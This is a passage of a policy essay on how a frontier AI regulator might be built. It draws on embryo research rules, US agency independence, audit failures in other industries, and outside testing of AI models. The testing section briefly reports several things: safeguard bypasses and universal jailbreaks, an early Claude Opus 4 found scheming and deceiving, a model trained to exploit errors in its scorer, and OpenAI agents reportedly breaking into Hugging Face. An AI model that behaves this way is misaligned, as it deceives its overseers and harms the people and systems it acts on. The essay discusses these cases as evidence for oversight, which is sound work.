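Britain took a different approach to research on human embryos, where people disagreed about morality more than about safety. The birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, raised the question of what scientists could do with embryos left over from treatment. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended in 1984 that Parliament create a licensing body and forbid research on embryos more than 14 days old. At about that age an embryo develops the first trace of a body axis and normally can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days.

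The proposal for a regulator and a fixed time limit on keeping embryos may have kept embryo research legal in Britain. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990, when they could choose regulation instead of a ban, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let the research continue. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work the following year. It licenses fertility clinics and every research project that uses human embryos. The law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority, and makes it a crime to keep an embryo past 14 days.

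Because Parliament had settled the main moral question, the HFEA could concentrate on individual cases. In February 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos for research, about five months after her application became public. The HFEA was one of the first regulators to approve such work. The team was not allowed to implant the embryos. A year earlier Parliament had legalised a treatment that uses a second woman's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. The HFEA reviewed the science repeatedly and approved patients one at a time. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle announced the births of eight babies after the treatment. Some families waited years, but in the United States Congress has prevented the FDA from considering applications at all.

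The HFEA has been less reliable with routine supervision. After a court case over missing consent forms, it told clinics to check their records, and 51 of 109 found irregularities. Some parents had to go to court to be recognised as their children's legal parents.

The 14-day limit caused little difficulty for 25 years because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Then in 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for about 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2024 the HFEA supported extending it to 28 days, but only Parliament can do so. Scientists can also now use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos. The limit generally doesn't apply to these structures because they fall outside the law's definition of an embryo, so researchers have written a voluntary code for them.

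### Which features might carry over to AI

Regulators did best when they kept collecting evidence after writing a rule and could easily change it. The NIH could amend its guidelines without a new law, while the HFEA must wait for Parliament to change the 14-day limit. For AI, this favours setting a broad duty in law and leaving the details to guidance, as in British workplace safety. A new standard also costs much less if it applies to the next training run than if it forces a company to repeat a half-finished one. Builders of nuclear plants in the 1970s had to redo work in this way when standards changed during construction. An AI regulator could apply new standards only to future runs, except when a danger is urgent.

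The FDA's experience after 1992 suggests that delays are partly due to understaffing, and that a deadline works better when it requires the agency to decide than when it makes approval automatic. Under the pre-1962 rule, thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States if Kelsey had been too busy to object. Some AI proposals have the same weakness because they let a developer release a model once the testers' time runs out.

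AI differs most from medicine in the evidence available to a regulator. AI regulators lack large controlled trials, and they must also consider misuse. Most side effects of a drug don't depend on anyone's intentions, but the harm from an AI model depends partly on criminals who will look for uses that the testers missed. Rowe and Martin could study a weakened organism and learn something reassuring about the rest of their field. A weakened AI model is safer to test, but its behaviour may not reliably predict that of a stronger one.

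A general-purpose model also makes the two errors harder to weigh. Isakov and colleagues can recommend different thresholds for pancreatic and prostate cancer because a company seeks approval for a particular disease. The same AI model may help a chemist design a medicine, a pupil write an essay and a thief break into a bank. A single licensing decision has to cover all these uses, although *H* and *D* differ for each. A regulator could partly address this by licensing kinds of access. It might let hospitals and security researchers use a model before the public, much as drugs are first given to small groups of trial patients. If the developer publishes the weights, the regulator can no longer limit access this way, and the developer can't recall the model as Merck recalled Vioxx.

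Even supporters of licensing think it needs preparation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for an approval system for frontier AI, lists several measures governments should pursue seriously before applying one. The NIH had less to prepare in 1976, since universities already had secure laboratories and microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs.

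## Whether a regulator can stay independent of politicians and industry

Frances Kelsey was able to keep thalidomide off the American market partly because her superiors at the FDA backed her when the manufacturer complained. Officials who held back a frontier AI model would need similar backing against much richer companies, and some of the pressure might come from the president.

### Dismissal at will

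Courts enforce removal protection. If a statute lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a commissioner fired over a policy disagreement can sue to get the job back. Congress gave this protection in 1914 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1935, and dozens of American agencies now have similar rules.

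In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority opinion overrules the 1935 decision and holds that the president may dismiss at will the officials who carry out the law on the president's behalf. An agency does this when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies, or sues them for the government. Cass Sunstein's proposed AI commission would write rules and impose penalties, so the ruling would almost certainly apply to it.

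The majority mainly argues that voters can't fairly hold the president accountable for what a regulator does if the president can't dismiss that regulator. It also argues that agencies shielded from the president tend to fall under Congress's influence instead, and quotes in support a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. The dissenters reply that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887.

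On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates. It voted 5 to 4 to uphold the Fed governors' protection from removal and to let one of them, Lisa Cook, stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. The majority reasoned that the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had placed beyond the president's full control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that judges may look for a similar founding-era precedent before allowing another.

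An AI commission has no predecessor from the 1790s, so Sunstein thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make one independent. He therefore relies instead on a public promise from the president.

### Dismissals and an export order

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), President Trump has removed dozens of officials from independent commissions since January 2025, although they were protected from dismissal without cause, and members of at least eight agencies have sued. Michigan Public reports in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that he dismissed Democratic members of the agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. In June 2025 he also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,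 which people most often cite as a model for licensing AI. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders share the same goals.

Supporters of the ruling point out that it applies to any president, so a future president who wanted stricter AI rules could dismiss commissioners who were too lenient. The dismissals show that a president will use this power, but they don't show that the agencies' technical decisions became worse.

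The government also restricted an AI company without needing a regulator. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

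Officials had a safety reason for acting, because researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it carry out hacking tasks it should have refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official as saying the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

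Critics suspected other motives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes two rival explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, or that the administration was escalating a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The digital rights group EFF considers the Pentagon's earlier sanctions against Anthropic retaliation for those limits. A court had temporarily blocked the sanctions.

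None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders couldn't judge which explanation was right.

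The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model. According to an analysis on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the order restricted the models themselves and didn't specify which answers counted as controlled technology.

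The order made other companies more cautious. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that companies hesitated even to ask the White House for clearer rules, for fear of becoming the next target. Courts have little to review in this kind of political control, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

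### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration had meanwhile been writing a procedure for reviewing models before release. It finished the procedure around the beginning of August but didn't publish it. Companies had sent edits to a draft, but at a meeting in August officials wouldn't let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The June executive order classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold that decides which models count, but not the framework as a whole. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said the government wouldn't necessarily share material widely just because it was unclassified.

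The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, gives the group's view that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them first, without any law behind it. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the contents:

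- the seven-page framework
- a draft executive order that discusses legal authority
- 28 messages, nearly all of them telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could use a model early

The government argued that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, that the draft order contained confidential advice, and that the lists of partners came from companies' private customer records. The national security exemption covers only classified material, so officials may have classified the framework after August, or it may contain the secret threshold.

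Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack would help criminals. Those reasons don't explain why the public can't know which law the government relies on, or how a company can appeal. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June the White House had also told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of models, again citing national security.

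Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only large companies have read the rules, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up hoping to train a frontier model next year can't easily plan for a review without seeing its rules.

On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis treats this as a warning about every current plan for a federal AI regulator, because each would give power to someone the president can dismiss. He is right about that, but the president intervened in June even though AI had no regulator. The risk of political control is a strong argument against letting one official block models in secret, but a much weaker one against a statute that limits when officials may act and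 makes them explain themselves. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### Capture by industry

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors might be worth $100 million to each of five companies and cost each of 100 million customers $10. The companies will hire lobbyists, while few customers will write a letter. The companies are therefore likely to get the rule, even though customers lose $1 billion in total, twice what the companies gain.

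Stigler tested the theory that organised interests get the rules they want by studying the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Consistent with the theory, states with many farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, so lorries were little threat to them.

American aviation offers evidence on both sides. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and granted none. But in 1978 Congress opened the market over the objections of most large airlines, with the support of the board's chairman, Alfred Kahn. The board closed at the end of 1984. Stigler's theory explains well why the market stayed closed but does not easily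 explain why it opened.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say they think scholars often diagnose capture with little evidence. They want a critic to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Showing that a policy benefits companies isn't enough. Carpenter's earlier work on the FDA showed how large, established drug companies could get faster approvals from an unbiased regulator because officials already knew more about them.

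Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Strong capture is a reason to abolish a regulator, while weak capture is a reason to repair it. Capture can also weaken rules instead of creating barriers to competitors.

For AI, strong capture seems most likely under licensing. If the largest developers got regulators to adopt a licence test that only they could afford, the public might pay more for AI and be no safer. A regulator that collects incident reports has no comparable favour to offer them. Companies might persuade it to overlook some reports, but the public would still see the others.

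### How AI companies could gain influence

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
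| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The industry's high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures reflect what worried a small group of experts and don't measure how often each channel changes a policy. But they suggest that rules against bribery or blatant favours would not address most of what concerns people in the field.

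Hiring makes independence from industry difficult because a regulator needs people who have built frontier models. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later took private jobs had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to display their skill. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI testers who hope to join a laboratory might similarly search harder for serious flaws to show their skill, or search less thoroughly to please the laboratory.

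Companies can also influence officials without corrupting them. If a regulator's testers all learn about a model from its developer's documents, use the developer's tools and respect the developer's scientists, they may come to share the developer's view of which dangers matter. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Replacing dishonest officials won't fix it, but testers with their own methods and colleagues from other fields are more likely to notice what the company has missed.

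Political spending can influence the legislators who set a regulator's powers. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This split makes it harder for AI companies to act together to capture a regulator, but a regulator could still come to favour one company over another.

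The Slaughter ruling makes it easier for companies to use political pressure against a commission. Before it, a company that disliked a commission's decision had to persuade several commissioners who didn't need the president's approval to stay in office. Now the company might instead persuade the president to replace them.

### Which safeguards still work

A fixed term protects an official only if nobody can cut it short. FTC commissioners are still appointed for seven years, but the president can dismiss them at any time. The one remaining advantage of a single long term is that an official who can't be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the next appointment.

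A levy set by law keeps both legislators and companies from using the budget as a threat. American law lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't depend on Congress's annual budget. But in February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had chosen as the bureau's acting head, announced that it would not take its next payment. To keep an agency head from refusing money in this way, a levy for an AI regulator would need a minimum amount that officials must collect, though they could still spend it badly.

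Cooling-off rules delay a move from the regulator to a company it oversees. A strict rule, such as a two-year ban on working in the industry, could deter the engineers a regulator most needs, since few would accept both the ban and lower pay. A narrower rule might bar them from handling their former employer's models when they join and from lobbying their former colleagues at the regulator after they leave. The regulator could also pay staff their salary during any waiting period. For a British tester on £145,000, six months would cost £72,500, which is expensive but affordable for the most sensitive posts.

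Requiring regulators to publish their reasons may be the most useful safeguard left in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A president may replace the officials who cleared a model, but if the law requires evidence and a written explanation, their successors must still defend any ban on it in court. Courts do enforce procedural rules, as when a judge set aside the votes of the replaced vaccine committee in March 2026. Officials could leave dangerous details out of the published version and show them to the judge privately.

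Congress could also require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts. But a president could then stop the commission from acting by dismissing members. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because President Trump had dismissed a member and left it one short of the minimum. Such a rule makes sense for a commission whose greatest danger is that it might ban a model for political reasons, but it is a poor choice for one that must respond to emergencies.

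The remaining option is to place part of the regulator's work outside the executive branch. The Slaughter opinion says that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and it distinguishes powers to investigate and inform from powers to enforce. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, already works this way. The president can't act alone to dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term.

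A similar office could test AI models and publish its findings even if the White House objected, but it couldn't block a model or fine a developer. If a company illegally refused access, the executive would normally decide whether to sue, so a president could protect a favoured company by doing nothing. Congress could use its own subpoenas, though these are often slow. The United States can therefore have an independent evaluator or a powerful regulator that answers to the president, but probably not a single body that is both independent and powerful.

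### Europe and Britain

Since a 1958 case called Meroni, the EU's Court of Justice has prevented the Union from giving wide discretion to agencies that its treaties don't mention. In 2014, however, it allowed the EU's financial markets agency to ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law closely defined when it could do so. An independent EU agency for AI could probably hold similar powers if legislators specified when it could use them, but they gave the powers to the Commission instead.

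The Commission also negotiates trade agreements, which creates a conflict of interest. In September 2025 it delayed a fine on Google for several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns, while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. It then fined Google €2.95 billion. The same commissioners would decide whether to fine an American developer under the AI Act.

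The EU protects its privacy regulators better. National data protection authorities must have "complete independence", and the Court of Justice has enforced the rule. In 2014 it ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early when it reorganised the authority. Legislators could extend the same standard to the national bodies that enforce the AI Act.

Britain has no such constitutional obstacle, because Parliament can give a regulator whatever protection it likes, though it can also take that protection away. The arrangements differ considerably among the bodies below.

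| Body | Who can dismiss its head | Who controls its money |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | The president, for cause | The Fed, from its own income |
| US Federal Trade Commission | The president, at will | Mainly Congress |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU's budget authorities |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Ministers, within limits set by Parliament |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | The chancellor, if a committee of MPs agrees | The Treasury |
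| UK National Audit Office | Both houses of Parliament | Parliament |

Legal independence doesn't stop ministers from applying pressure. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition regulator, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down after ministers decided he wasn't doing enough for economic growth. They replaced him temporarily with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. At the time, the regulator was preparing to use new powers over the largest technology companies. Gurr's appointment shows how a politician's wish for growth and a company's wish for lighter rules can lead to the same decision, though it doesn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

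Britain's cooling-off rules are also fairly weak. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister founded the institute that tests frontier models, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office. The official watchdog told him not to lobby the government for them until two years after he left, but it could not punish a breach. He said he would give his pay to charity.

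If Parliament creates a frontier AI regulator, it could copy the budget office's rule and require a committee of MPs to approve the appointment and dismissal of the regulator's head. A government with a large majority might still be able to remove the head, but it would have to explain why to MPs in public.

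## Whether outside audits and public correction work

A president has to dismiss a regulator in public, but a company can simply replace an inconvenient private auditor the following year. Outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained, so they have difficulty telling how much this threat distorts audits. In western India, a team of economists measured the distortion by having the same pollution tested twice.

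### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the state regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet auditors and people at the plants said that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the samples.

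Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
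- engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings
- from the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more

The engineers also visited some of the plants under the old system and found 56% of readings within the legal limit. The auditors had reported nearly 85%, so about 29 in every 100 readings were falsely reported as compliant. Under the new system, about 5 in 100 were. The auditors' fabricated readings were fairly crude. For one air pollutant, they reported 73% of readings at the old-system plants as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

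In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Dishonest reporting therefore came largely from how the market worked and much less from a few dishonest firms, so removing those firms would have left most of the problem in place.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the fall at the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. The average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard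 deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not assign that change at random. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous flat fee and no rechecks could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and rechecks do less good if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient.

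Percentages from Indian textile mills are weak evidence about AI laboratories, but the same incentive exists in both, and it has led to expensive failures in much richer industries.

### Bond ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them.

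This happened partly because the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But who paid the agencies seems to have mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have an independent board assign agencies to certain bonds, much as the researchers were then assigning auditors in Gujarat. The final law called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never set up the system.

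A bond rating is a forecast, so an honest agency can still be wrong. The contents of a breast implant are much easier to check, yet the French company PIP deceived its certifier about them. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law let a private firm certify such products, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced every visit, so PIP's staff could hide the silicone. The inspectors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

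TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it as well. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence of a problem. A Paris court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. In 2000, by contrast, the American FDA inspected PIP over a different type of implant and listed at least 11 breaches of manufacturing rules. PIP had not hired those inspectors and could not replace them. The EU now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

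### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, which goes further than hiring private certifiers. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system when the company developed the 737 MAX, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

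During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. A congressional investigation also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised employees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

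Delegation alone can't explain the failure of oversight on the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has relied on company employees in some form for decades, while flying became far safer, and those employees often know an aircraft better than any official could. The arrangement failed when the design changed after the FAA had reviewed it and nobody made sure the FAA reviewed it again. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints to this work and restricted delegation for the most critical new features. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so reviews of AI models could go out of date sooner.

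### Inspecting the auditors

After auditors approved false accounts at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most of the others every three years. These inspections resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, but companies still choose and pay their auditors instead of having them randomly assigned. Three former heads of the SEC had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

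The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign audit firms. Some countries, including China for many years, refused to let American inspectors in, so researchers could compare auditors who expected an inspection with those who didn't. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied the gradual introduction of inspections in the United States and found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news afterwards, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

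More than 600 small audit firms left the market after 2002. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that these firms had generally been worse auditors than the ones that stayed. Their departure was a success if they were careless, but AI has only a handful of competent auditors, so a similar loss there would be harder to absorb.

Inspections did not make audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors concluded that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. To improve its inspection results, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection and reworked some of the files. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The auditors in Gujarat couldn't prepare for checks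 in this way because they knew that engineers would recheck one reading in five but didn't know which ones.

### A wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

The best-known test of open correction is an error by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. In a 2007 report, the panel stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Ice hundreds of metres thick could not melt that fast. The report cited a campaign document from the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. The date may also come partly from a 1996 study that projected a large decline in the world's mountain glaciers by 2350.

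Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors hadn't dealt with their comments properly. In November 2009 an Indian government paper disputed claims of rapid melting, and the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Graham Cogley, a Canadian glaciologist, traced the date back through its sources. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, more than two years after publication.

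The correction was slow, but Cogley needed nobody's permission to make it. Because the report was public and named its source, a specialist with a library could trace the error. The error was also in a long regional chapter, not in the summary that most ministers read.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall but that the panel had responded slowly and poorly to errors. It recommended that the editors who oversee peer review ensure that authors answer important comments. In 2011 the panel adopted a formal procedure for corrections. People can report a suspected error, the scientists in charge of that part of the report assess it, and the panel publishes a correction if they agree. The procedure's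 weakness is that people responsible for a report help to judge complaints about it.

In 2010, a Dutch agency rechecked the IPCC's regional conclusions and invited the public to report possible mistakes through a website. One known error came from the agency itself, which had told the IPCC that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level. The correct figure was 26%, and a further 29% was at risk of river flooding.

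### Reporting near misses

In aviation, the people who made a mistake often have the best information about it. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

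The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. Pilots must report within ten days to qualify for the FAA's waiver of penalties, which doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Nobody can say exactly how many lives this has saved, because engines, training and collision warnings also improved over the same period. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only mean that more people are choosing to report.

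Reports also have no effect unless someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come fairly close together near the airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft had been within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on this data.

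### What outsiders have found in AI

Outside testers of AI models regularly find real faults, and companies often fix them quickly. In 2025 the US government's testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with another trick could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Gadinis recounts that in 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute received GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The institute published the result.

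An outside finding can also concern the whole model. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice, said it had since largely corrected a training fault in the early version, and released a later one. It is much harder to find public examples of an outside finding that delayed a finished and profitable model. Most documented changes are repairs that cost the developer little.

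Testers' findings depend on how much access they have. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer would, and it failed. One failure is weak evidence, since other teams might have done better with the same access.

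Testing a model doesn't reveal every failure at the company that built it. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the concerns went unheeded. To discover ignored warnings, an auditor would need to interview staff and read internal messages, as financial auditors and accident investigators do.

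Evaluators have also had to accept limits on what they publish. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it unusually detailed answers about how the model was trained, but required approval of the report by OpenAI's communications and legal staff, a condition METR disclosed. METR's reassuring conclusion also rested partly on statements from OpenAI that it couldn't verify. By the spring of 2026, according to Gadinis, METR had a month's access to unreleased models at four laboratories at once. That is a large improvement, but the access still depended on the companies' invitation.

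Public flaw-finding has a shorter record. In 2024 Anthropic offered rewards to 183 invited testers for a universal jailbreak of a new safeguard. They spent about 3,000 hours on it and found none. In February 2025 the company let anyone try to break a version that refused fewer harmless questions. Within a week four people had passed all eight challenges, and one of those people had used a universal jailbreak. Because the two versions differed, the results don't allow a fair comparison of invited testers with the public, but stopping after the first round would have left the company too confident.

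The Allen Institute for AI tried something closer to a full correction process in August 2024. At a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for ways its open model, OLMo, departed from its published documentation. A panel that included the institute's own staff judged the reports, paid for the good ones and decided what to change in the documents. Sean McGregor and colleagues described the exercise, which was short and involved an open model and a friendly developer. A developer of a closed model would have more to hide and would receive complaints all year.

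New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software has had a poor record since enforcement began in July 2023. Employers must publish the audits, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The city department that enforces the law looked at 32 companies and found one apparent breach, but the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, in a review published in December 2025.

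### The accord beside Gujarat

The White House accord asks its six signatories for outside audits, and it can be compared directly with Gujarat's old and new systems.

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company |
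| Rechecks of the auditor's work | Rare | 20% of readings, without warning | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay from the second year | None |
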